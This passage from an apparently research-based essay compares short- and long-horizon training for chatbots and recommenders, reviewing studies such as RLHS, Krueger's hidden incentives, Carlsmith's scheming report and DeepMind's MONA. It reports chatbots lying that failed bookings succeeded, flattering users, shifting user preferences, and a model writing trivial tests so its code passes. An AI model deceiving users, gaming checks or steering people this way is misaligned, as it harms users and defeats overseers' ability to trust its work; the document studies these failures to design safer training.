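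Their experiments don't settle whether still longer horizons are worse. They trained over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with training over one or two. They attribute this to their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long horizons improve.

### The booking that failed

The fourth setting shows how a longer view can be safer. A user asks a chatbot to book a flight, hotel or show, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users give poor ratings when the chatbot mentions the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

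Suppose the user rates the chatbot once straight away and again on the day of travel. The ratings here are invented.

| Reply | Rating straight away | Rating on the day of travel |
|---|---|---|
| "Your flight is booked" (false) | 9 | 1 |
| "The booking failed" | 4 | 7 |

The lie gets an immediate rating of 9 and the honest reply gets 4, so single-question scoring with the immediate rating rewards the lie. The later rating is 7 for the honest reply and 1 for the lie, because the honest reply gave the user time to book elsewhere. Adding the two ratings puts the honest reply only slightly ahead, at 11 to 10. If the later rating is multiplied by a discount factor γ, the honest reply scores higher only when 4 + 7γ > 9 + γ, so γ must be above about 0.83. If the day of travel is ten steps away, γ must be above 0.98.

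A discount factor that high would also have rewarded the ministry's oracle for exaggerating its forecasts. A session-level reward wouldn't necessarily help either, because the session usually ends before the user reaches the airport. In the experiment, the session ended after two turns, and the lie was never exposed.

A safer option is to rate each answer once, after a delay, without adding the ratings of later answers, as the operators of the low-bandwidth oracle do. But this gives the chatbot an incentive to influence what happens before the rating, and critics of outcome-based feedback argue that it brings back multi-step reward hacking.

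A late rating also misses some manipulation. A user who has been talked out of a trip never discovers that the booking failed, and may even be grateful for the advice. The experiment suggests that training on late ratings would teach a chatbot to manipulate users this way. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them.

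### Showing raters the consequences first

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting users suffer harm, such as a missed flight, to train a chatbot is hard to justify. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. In this method, called hindsight simulation, a simulated shopper talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed, and the shopper rates the chatbot after learning the outcome.

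The difference from an ordinary rating lies in whose picture of the world the score depends on. Let U(s) be how well the shopper's choice turns out if the facts are s. Then

immediate rating ≈ average of U(s) over the facts the shopper believes

hindsight rating ≈ average of U(s) over the facts in the simulator

The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by convincing the shopper that a poor television is good. It can't change the facts in the simulator, as long as the designers keep the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. It can still raise the hindsight rating by influencing what the shopper buys, but only if the purchase turns out well in the simulation.

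Liang and colleagues also calculate how much hindsight a rater needs. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ measures how much the shopper cares about later consequences, not how many of the chatbot's later answers count. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 9 when N is 0, as with ordinary ratings. The maximum error falls to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The formula assumes the consequences shown are accurate.

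In the shopping experiments, the chatbot knew the features of three products and the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers scored each outcome by its real value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

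Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real value of purchases fell to −0.71. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the real value was 0.18. The real value was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the consequences, although its simulations were less accurate. So the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, at least when the question is whether a product has a particular feature.

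Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | Real value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
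| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This result is the best evidence here that a longer view can make a chatbot safer, because it comes from real people and shows a large benefit. It doesn't support crediting an answer with the scores of later answers, since hindsight simulation extends only what the rater sees.

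The method has the same limitation as the late rating for bookings. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their second rating couldn't show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also expect that a simple simulation won't capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

### Harm that users don't notice

A false belief may go unnoticed, unlike a missing flight reservation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort the users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values.

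Ratings were lower when there were signs of actual harm, but only for some kinds of harm. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgements in ways that weren't true to their own values, often with regret. It was still above average when they had come to believe something false. Training on later ratings would therefore penalize harm that users come to regret, but could still reward harm they never notice.

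Changing the scorer may help where waiting longer doesn't. Anthropic had trained a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer, to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit this kind of harm. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common harmful ones were. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it offers little protection.

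### Comparing short and long horizons

Few experiments compare manipulation over different time horizons. *CogManip* (2026) used instructions, not training, to give chatbots goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 began using emotional control strategies, while GPT-5.4's behavior hardly changed. This suggests a longer-term goal can produce manipulation in some models, but doesn't show what training on such a goal would do.

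*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports reward hacking with both single replies and whole conversations. Some of the tricks were the same in both cases, including offering users a set of options instead of an open question.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, came closest to comparing rewards at different distances. They work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, from agreeing in their next messages to returning days later. In simulated conversations, they then used different predictions to choose the best of four possible replies at each turn. The table compares each method with choosing at random. The first three columns are in percentage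 points.

| Replies chosen for | Predicted chance of return | Messages showing agreement | Messages showing insight | Words per user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's agreement | +1.47 | +8.59 | −0.82 | −2.40 |
| User's return within days | +0.78 | +0.11 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| A mix of 26 signals | +1.54 | +1.25 | +0.24 | −0.31 |

Choosing replies for agreement produced flattery. Users also showed fewer signs of distress, but Zhu and colleagues think this was because users wrote and confided less. Choosing replies by the predicted chance that the user would return avoided the flattery, but mostly because it changed very little. That chance was almost the same for all four replies, so the method had little basis for choosing among them. This is the credit assignment problem again, and it means the result isn't good evidence that a longer horizon is safer.

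The first column is more worrying, because choosing for agreement raised the predicted chance of return almost as much as the mix of 26 signals did. A strong enough reward for return could therefore teach a chatbot to flatter. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its update on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If it measured that satisfaction by whether people came back, it might still reward flattery.

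## Recommender systems and trained models: long-term aims under short-term scoring

Companies often build a long-term measure, such as whether users come back, into recommender systems that still pick each output separately. These systems never add up the rewards from several choices, so they seem to have no more incentive to plan ahead than an oracle under single-question scoring, although retraining can create that incentive.

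### How retraining lengthens the horizon

In 2016, YouTube chose videos by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that a company might look past the next click because scoring clicks alone favours clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

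Carroll and colleagues then work out what happens if the company keeps retraining such a system. A model predicts the long-term metric for each video the system could recommend, and the system shows the user the one with the highest prediction. The company records how the sessions turned out, retrains the model on those records, and deploys it again.

In this invented example, a video site predicts how many more minutes each user will watch. A new user who gets a comedy clip watches it for 10 minutes and then watches other things for 20. A new user who gets part one of a conspiracy series watches it for 5 minutes, then watches for another 35 if part two comes next, or another 5 if a comedy clip does. The site's first records date from when it picked videos at random, so half the people who had seen part one got part two.

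| User | Recommended video | Minutes predicted by first version | Minutes predicted by second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Comedy clip | 30 | 30 |
| New | Part one | 25 | 40 |
| Has just seen part one | Comedy clip | 5 | 5 |
| Has just seen part one | Part two | 35 | 35 |

The first version shows new users the comedy clip, but shows part two to anyone who has just seen part one. As long as the site still tries part one on a few new users, its records will show that part one leads to 40 minutes of watching. The second version therefore recommends part one to everyone. This loses 5 minutes of watching on the first video but gains 15 afterwards, even though each version only picked the video with the highest number.

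This loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called policy iteration. Retraining measures how well the current policy does, and picking the video with the highest prediction improves on it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one trained to maximise the long-term metric directly. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the horizon of such a system is the longest horizon in any metric it optimises. If the site had scored each video only by the minutes people spent on that video, retraining would not have passed any later viewing back to earlier recommendations, and new users would have kept getting the comedy clip.

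The same reasoning applies to chatbots. In SWEET-RL, a critic trained on recorded conversations scored each reply, so the assistant couldn't raise its score by influencing what the user said next. That incentive would return if a company kept retraining the critic on the assistant's latest conversations. It would also return if the company chose replies using a model that predicts whether users will come back, and repeatedly retrained that model.

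The proof describes an idealised loop. In practice, long-term metrics are hard to predict well, users change for other reasons, and recommenders filter and reorder their choices to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect. A company could look for the effect by checking whether successive versions of its recommender select videos that get less immediate watching but lead to longer sessions.

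### When training selects between models

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that a system can develop a long horizon even when every score is immediate. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve a system's performance but its training wouldn't teach that behaviour. Single-question scoring is meant to hide the incentive to steer, and their experiments tested whether it stays hidden.

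In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current score by half a point and raises the next round's score by a full point. The ministry's oracle faced the same kind of choice when it could give a worse forecast today to get easier questions tomorrow. So cooperation is the failure here, and an agent trained with γ = 0 should always defect.

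Agents trained with a simple reinforcement learning algorithm learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though each still learned with γ = 0. An agent that cooperated in the last round starts the next one a full point ahead, so it is more likely to be copied.

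Q-learning, another common algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, failed without any copying. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It couldn't see its previous move and usually repeated it, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation and earn a reward of 0, while defection tended to follow defection and earn −0.5. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would always have earned a higher reward in the current round.

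These results qualify the rule from causal influence diagrams that an agent has no incentive to control the next question if the next reward doesn't count towards its objective. That rule describes an agent that perfectly maximises its stated objective, but the training algorithm may select for something slightly different.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Users click on articles according to their interests, grow more interested in any topic the site puts at the top, and visit more often if they like what they see. The recommender learns only to predict the next click. It can become more accurate by learning what people like, but also by making their tastes more predictable or driving away users who are hard to predict. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. In most runs, a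 single type of user eventually dominated.

Some of this change would happen with any accurate recommender, so the researchers also compared systems at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change in users above 60% accuracy and less change below it. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how much a real news site changes them. But it shows that adding a selection step can increase the change while the score stays the same.

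Companies also select between models. Suppose a company tries several versions of a chatbot on users for two weeks and keeps the one with the best ratings in the second week. A version whose early answers made people easier to please would have an advantage, even if the company had trained every version one answer at a time. But the selection would be much weaker than in the experiments, because a company compares only a handful of versions a few times a year.

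Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever the first has done to the users. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to almost the level seen without population-based training, but it did not work on the simulated news site.

### Removing the reward for changing users

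In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) took a different approach to the simulated news site. They keep the long horizon but remove one path through which an action can earn reward. The designer first identifies the part of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means, which the researchers call "delicate". Users' preferences are an example, since nobody can easily write down which preferences people ought to have. The system then earns reward as if those preferences had developed the way they would under some default behaviour.

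Suppose a user would click on 30% of sports articles and 30% of politics articles. A recommender shows so much politics that the user's click rate on politics rises to 60%. An ordinary score credits the recommender with the 60%. A path-specific score that freezes preferences at their starting point still counts politics at 30%, so the recommender gains nothing by changing the user's preferences.

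Farquhar and colleagues trained 20 recommenders on simulated users with ten types of interest. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders get copied. One version of the score assumed that users kept their initial preferences. Another estimated how preferences would have developed if the site had recommended articles at random, and a third assumed that each user would slowly come to like their favourite topic even more. All three reduced the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Users' loyalty to the site changed as much as before. The researchers intended this, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

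Users' tastes still drifted in this simulation, because people in it become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and an accurate recommender changes them more because it repeatedly shows them their favourite topics. Removing the incentive to change users therefore keeps them safe only if ordinary good service doesn't change them for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and they don't know how to prove that a system meets it.

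The same experiment helps explain why context swapping had failed. Swapping slowed learning at first, so tastes drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and tastes drifted more than under the ordinary method. Swapping also weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced.

For an oracle, a path-specific score could in principle credit a clarifying question for improving the final answer without rewarding the oracle for changing what the user wants. CollabLLM's document-editing task did something similar by comparing each finished document with a fixed article. With real users, designers have to estimate what the users would have wanted if the conversation had gone differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't reveal this for effects that unfold over several steps, so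 designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

Tutoring is a harder case because the tutor is supposed to change the student. A score that held the student's knowledge fixed would give no credit for teaching. A designer could perhaps hold fixed only the student's confidence or liking for the tutor, but would then have to separate those from knowledge. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it gives the system no credit for helping people improve those preferences.

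### Short-sighted training and long-term goals

The problems so far come from training that rewards long-term effects without the designer noticing. Even if a designer avoids all of them, so that nothing after the current answer affects how training adjusts the oracle, the oracle might still reason about the long term. People who disagree about whether short-sighted training can produce competitive systems agree on this.

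One reason is that a score for a single answer can depend on a forecast of its later effects. Suppose a supervisor rates each of the oracle's answers to the biologist by how much it will probably help her study in the end. To earn a high rating for telling her to log the temperature of every dish, the oracle has to work out what she will need three questions later. If the supervisor's forecasts were perfect, the highest-rated answers would be those an oracle trained on the study's final result would give. This training therefore favours an oracle that can reason about the whole project, even though each answer is scored separately.

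Being able to reason about the future is different from having goals for it. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes the goals that training pressures a model to have from the goals it actually learns. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes could learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals might earn the same reward, since training punishes the second only when it leads the model to give up coins within the ten minutes to get more later. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has had only a few billion years to select for anything but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

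Carlsmith also warns that designers can misjudge the span of time over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences. What they call an episode is usually a natural unit, such as a game of chess or one conversation, but the results on Q-learning and population-based training show that the span can be longer than the episode. Carlsmith recommends examining the details of a training process and running experiments on it before assuming that the two match.

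An oracle that had learned to aim for high scores on all future questions could behave well throughout training if its training questions were unrelated and it had no chance to give up score on one question to gain on another. But in use, the ministry's next question depends on today's forecast. The oracle might then exaggerate to bring on easier questions, even though single-question scoring had never rewarded this.

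Rating short-term behaviour by its expected long-term results may make a model more likely to develop long-term goals. In Carlsmith's example, a company wants a model that will maximise its profit over the next year. Training the model on many year-long episodes would take too long, so the company rewards whatever looks likely to lead to profit. If this works, the model will have the goal the company intended, which extends far beyond its training episodes. Because the company can't see the eventual results, it may struggle to tell a model that would pursue profit honestly from one that would do great harm in the process.

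### Reward now or reward later

A model might also come to want reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the usual picture, in which the model wants a high reward in the current episode, and argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible. For an oracle, the important difference is how much future reward the model cares about. If it wants only a high score for the current answer, it has no reason to steer later questions, but if it also wants high scores for its later answers, or for other copies of itself, it has the incentive to steer that single-question scoring was supposed to remove.

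A model might count every copy's reward as its own, because much of the text that models learn from treats an AI as one character with a name. If episodes never affect one another, training does little to correct this wider aim, because the aim doesn't lower the model's reward. If episodes do affect one another, a model that gives up reward to help other copies is penalised, so training should narrow its aim. The model could instead learn to hide the wider aim during training, but that takes planning and an understanding of how it is being trained. *Single-question scoring* on unrelated questions leaves a wider aim largely uncorrected, because it gives the model few chances to give up reward for other copies.

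Good behaviour in training can't establish what motivates a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that models with very different motivations can all behave in ways that training rewards. Models may not consistently pursue reward at all. In a discussion under *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one participant argues that a model that always sought reward in the current episode would be less trustworthy in everyday use than existing models.

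Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies follow whatever they believe the grader wants, their code will differ. They measured the difference in how often the two copies used the style and called it the grader gap.

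They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, for example on a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

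This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader, but it doesn't show how far into the future the model's goals extend. A model would follow the grader whether its goal was to get a high score now or to avoid being retrained so that it could pursue some later aim. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both cases.

To test how far ahead a model pursues reward, researchers would have to let it give up points now for a later gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They could adapt the method of invented documents. One copy of the model would learn that a certain kind of answer loses points now but brings easier questions later, and the other would learn only that it loses points. Both copies should avoid that answer if the model optimizes only for its current score, but the first should give it more often than the second if the model optimizes for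 later reward.

The researchers would need a model whose training had scored each question alone. Otherwise, a positive result might only mean that the scoring had covered a longer period than anyone realised. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because a model with long-term aims would have a reason to refuse the trade if it suspected a test. Nobody seems to have published this kind of test on a large language model.

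## Approval in place of outcomes: the MONA experiments with language models

A supervisor who rates answers by how much they will probably help can reward the oracle for telling the biologist to log temperatures, without waiting for her results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns only its own score, as in single-question scoring, but the score includes approval, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made before anyone sees the results. The overseer can be a person, a group or another language model.

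### What the objective rewards

MONA drops the later rewards that a discounted sum would count. It keeps only the answer's own reward, rₜ, and adds the approval, Aₜ:

credit for the answer at turn t = rₜ + Aₜ

If the legal chatbot guesses, it still scores 0.5, because the user then leaves and the overseer has no later benefit to approve. Asking scores 0 immediately, but the overseer can add a forecast of 0.95 for the next answer, so asking now scores higher than guessing.

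Farquhar and colleagues state the safety benefit as a theorem about control incentives. When an agent trained with MONA chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the situation the action immediately creates, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later situation or reward. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every situation and reward that follows, until the end of the episode. The proof uses a causal influence diagram. Under MONA, the agent optimizes only the immediate reward and the approval, and no arrow in the diagram leads from a later event to either of them.

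So the chatbot has no incentive to steer the user's next question, but it still has an incentive to impress the overseer. If a rater wrongly expects a reply to turn out well, it gets the same reward as a reply that will. MONA therefore can't stop a chatbot from learning to flatter its raters within a single reply, as the therapy chatbot did. It addresses only multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps.

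The theorem covers only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could still set up a later hack by accident, or because it has acquired goals that its rewards didn't encourage.

### A model that writes its own tests

The main language-model experiment gives a model the chance to make its own exam easier. The model is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, and each episode has two steps:

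1. The model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. A fixed copy of the model rates the tests. A test earns 1 point if its input is valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The average counts for a tenth as much as the score for the code.
2. The model sees the problem and its own tests, and writes a program. It earns the share of its tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 points for each character of code.

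The rater checks whether the tests are correct but not how much of the problem they cover, so ten copies of one easy, correct test get full marks. The researchers had ten to twenty tests of their own for each problem, which they kept out of training and used to check whether the programs worked.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA, using the same ratings. Ordinary training based the reward for writing tests on the tests' own rating and the program's later score, while MONA used only the tests' rating. That rating serves as approval here because good tests matter only as a means to a good program.

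Both versions soon wrote better programs, but their tests diverged. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. Partway through training, the ordinary version tested the function only on single words and an empty string. The MONA version also tried whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. This passed every test and was eight characters shorter than a program that sorted the list, which saved another 0.016 points. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary version usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same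 value.

A developer who saw only the training reward would have chosen the version that wrote worse programs. The ordinary version received more reward because it had learned to write tests that almost any program could pass, while the MONA version wrote harder tests and failed more of them. The MONA version did better on the researchers' own tests because, unlike the ordinary version, it had to write programs that solved the problem in order to pass the tests it set itself.

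Because only the crediting rule differed, this is strong evidence that passing the later reward back to the tests caused the cheating. MONA prevented the cheating without the rater having to notice it. Both versions tried easy tests during training, but MONA gave those tests no extra reward for being easier for the program to pass.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much usefulness approval can recover. The rater gave no credit for varied tests, so the variety in the MONA version's tests probably came from behavior it had before training. The researchers had also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. A harder trial would use a task where the model has to learn something it doesn't already do from the overseer's forecasts.

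In a second experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to use applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, but training with MONA did not.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce the hack. In early versions of the test-writing task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods led to honest behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, which would have raised both agents' total reward. The agents tried this, sometimes by telling each other their limits, but eventually settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with their training set-up.

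### Where approval comes from

MONA protects against multi-step hacking only if approval doesn't depend on what the system's action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The middle column shows how each would work for a tutor's hint.

| Source of approval | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | A teacher judges whether the hint would help if she taught the rest of the lesson | The system learns only steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
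| The overseer forecasts how useful the step will be if the AI continues | The teacher judges how much the hint will help if the AI tutor carries on | The overseer may miss the value of an unfamiliar step |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | The teacher consults a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on results | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
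| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The teacher gives the rest of the lesson and sees the test result | The system may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The AI tutor teaches a simulated student, who takes a test | Training rewards hacks that work in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the task in reality | The AI tutor teaches the real student, whose test result becomes the approval | The incentives are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

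Farquhar and colleagues expect that, in many cases, the right choice will be for the overseer to forecast how useful a step will be if the AI continues with the task. This is less restrictive than requiring overseers to plan the whole task, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced.

The MONA experiments also included a seemingly safe method that failed to prevent reward hacking. In the loan task, a frozen model, which was no longer learning, made the final decision, and the result served as approval for the first step. The model in training could no longer cooperate with a later version of itself, but it learned to influence the frozen model instead. Reward hacking returned even though each step still earned only its own score.

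CollabLLM uses simulated conversations, so it is closest to letting the AI finish the task in a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues think such methods give up most of MONA's benefit. Some protection remains, because training can't reward the assistant for exploiting anything the simulator leaves out. If the simulated user never gets lonely, for example, the assistant can't be rewarded for exploiting loneliness. But the simulated user is a fixed model that the assistant may learn to exploit, as the loan model exploited the frozen decision-maker.

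Much of the evidence that a longer view makes AI more useful comes from this less safe end of the scale. It includes the tutors rewarded for simulated students' test results. SWEET-RL also belongs there, because its critic learned to judge single turns from how conversations ended, and MONA rules out scores based on outcomes in this way. So does hindsight simulation, which shows raters what happens after an answer.

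CLARITI, the model that asks users about software bugs, is nearer the safe end because its judge never saw what the questions led to, yet the questions still helped. The judge's standards were based partly on the outcomes of earlier runs of the coding agent, but CLARITI couldn't influence those runs because they took place before its training. This suggests a practical compromise in which designers study past results to improve the overseer's forecasts but keep the results of the system's own answers out of its reward.

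Farquhar and colleagues left finding the best balance between safety and creativity on this scale to others. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this problem in a simple grid world.

### Who has to do the predicting

The dispute over the drawbacks of training on approval began before MONA. In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that using approval makes training much harder for little gain in safety. Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, defended the use of approval.

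Ngo mainly argues, as Leike and colleagues had warned earlier, that people would have to do the credit assignment, which means predicting which actions will lead to a good result. They would therefore need to understand in advance every method they want the system to learn. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo could train it using a simple rule for who had won. Ngo thinks they would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merit of each move.

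His everyday example is an agent that sends an e-mail. Under approval, the supervisor must decide immediately whether the e-mail was good. Under ordinary training, the supervisor can give it a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent then, and the algorithm will credit some of that reward to the e-mail.

The supervisor could also wait for the reply and then score the e-mail on its own. Ngo calls this "semi-myopia". The algorithm still credits each action only with its own score, but the supervisor has seen the consequences. This makes the supervisor's job easier but leaves more room for manipulation. If an agent's first nine messages deceive the supervisor into admiring the tenth, the supervisor may look back and approve of all ten. On MONA's scale, semi-myopia is close to using the real outcome.

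Ngo also argues that crediting each step separately adds no safety in itself. Let M(s, a) be the full score, including approval, for giving answer a in conversation s. An ordinary reward that favours exactly the same behaviour is

R = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the conversation after the user replies, and the maximum is over all the answers a′ that the system could give next. For the legal chatbot, the clarifying question scores 0.95 and so does the best answer that can follow it. With γ at 1, the ordinary reward for the question is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Nothing follows the final answer, so its reward is 0.95. The formula has turned the approval back into the original rewards for the session.

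Shah accepts the mathematics but sees no reason to convert approval back into rewards, because approval already solves the credit assignment problem and the system would then have to solve it again. He also agrees that asking people for approval would be a serious handicap if they could specify the right reward.

He argues mainly that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong reward over a long period can often get more reward by gaining resources or avoiding correction, whatever the reward is. An agent trained on approval benefits from such steps only if the overseer thinks they are good. Shah's example is an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this scored points. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

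Ngo replies that a careful supervisor could penalise the same behaviour under ordinary training. The test-writing experiment weakens this reply, because under both methods the rater judged every set of tests, and the ordinarily trained model still found a hack that the rater missed. MONA helped by removing the reward for finding such a hack.

Ngo's deeper objection is that forecasts good enough to train a capable system may expose the supervisor to manipulation again. He imagines a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction will contain the propaganda and may persuade the supervisor. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but then the supervisor couldn't reward work whose value depends on detail, such as choosing the right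 bolts for a rocket months before it flies.

Shah hopes that help from AI can keep overseers more capable than the system they are training. He also thinks people often judge actions by habits and rules of thumb, without predicting every consequence. If so, an overseer could disapprove of a deceptive paragraph without imagining the whole novel. Shah says their main disagreement is whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences.

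### A clarifying question and a hint

The legal chatbot example favors Shah's argument. A lawyer knows that the deadline depends on the kind of case, so she can easily predict the value of asking which kind it is. Her prediction can also be badly wrong without doing harm. Asking is worth 0.95 and guessing is worth 0.5, so the chatbot will learn to ask as long as she rates asking above 0.5.

Suppose instead that the company makes a small error in the session-level reward by adding a bonus of 0.05 for every turn, which it takes as a sign that users are engaged. Asking and then answering takes two turns and earns 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.05. If the chatbot draws out the conversation and answers only on turn 30, it earns 0.95 + 30 × 0.05 = 2.45. Training then favours anything that prolongs the conversation, including vague answers and false alarms.

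Now suppose the lawyer overrates every clarifying question by the same 0.05. When the user has already said that the case is civil, answering earns 0.95 and a needless question earns 1.00, so the chatbot asks the question and wastes a turn. It might ask a second needless question, but the lawyer can see the conversation so far and would presumably stop approving. The credit for a reply doesn't include bonuses from later turns, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the user want to stay.

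Tutoring supports Ngo's argument better. The value of a hint depends on how a particular student thinks and may not show until an exam weeks later. The two volunteers who ranked tutors' messages for Scarlatos and colleagues barely agreed about which would draw a correct reply. If people can't agree about a student's next reply, their forecasts of what the student will remember next month may be little better than chance. Scoring hints by test results would replace some of that guesswork with evidence, and could reward a way of teaching no teacher had thought of.

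But a test can also reward bad teaching, as it did when the tutor trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues learned to give away solutions. Most teachers would have rejected those messages. With a low penalty for giving solutions away, the tutor learned to reveal them in small pieces instead. As in the test-writing experiment, the system was trained both to get its individual steps past a judge and to earn a later reward. If the tutor were trained on approval alone, it would get no credit for the student's test score, so training would give it less incentive to disguise the answer. It might still learn to set trivial steps if the teacher mistook them for good guidance.

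Approval is therefore likely to recover the kinds of help whose value people already understand. The prompt for GPT Tutor, the chatbot in the Turkish school experiment, similarly relied on what teachers already knew. Neither approach would help much in finding out which of two unfamiliar hints works better.

### What MONA gives up

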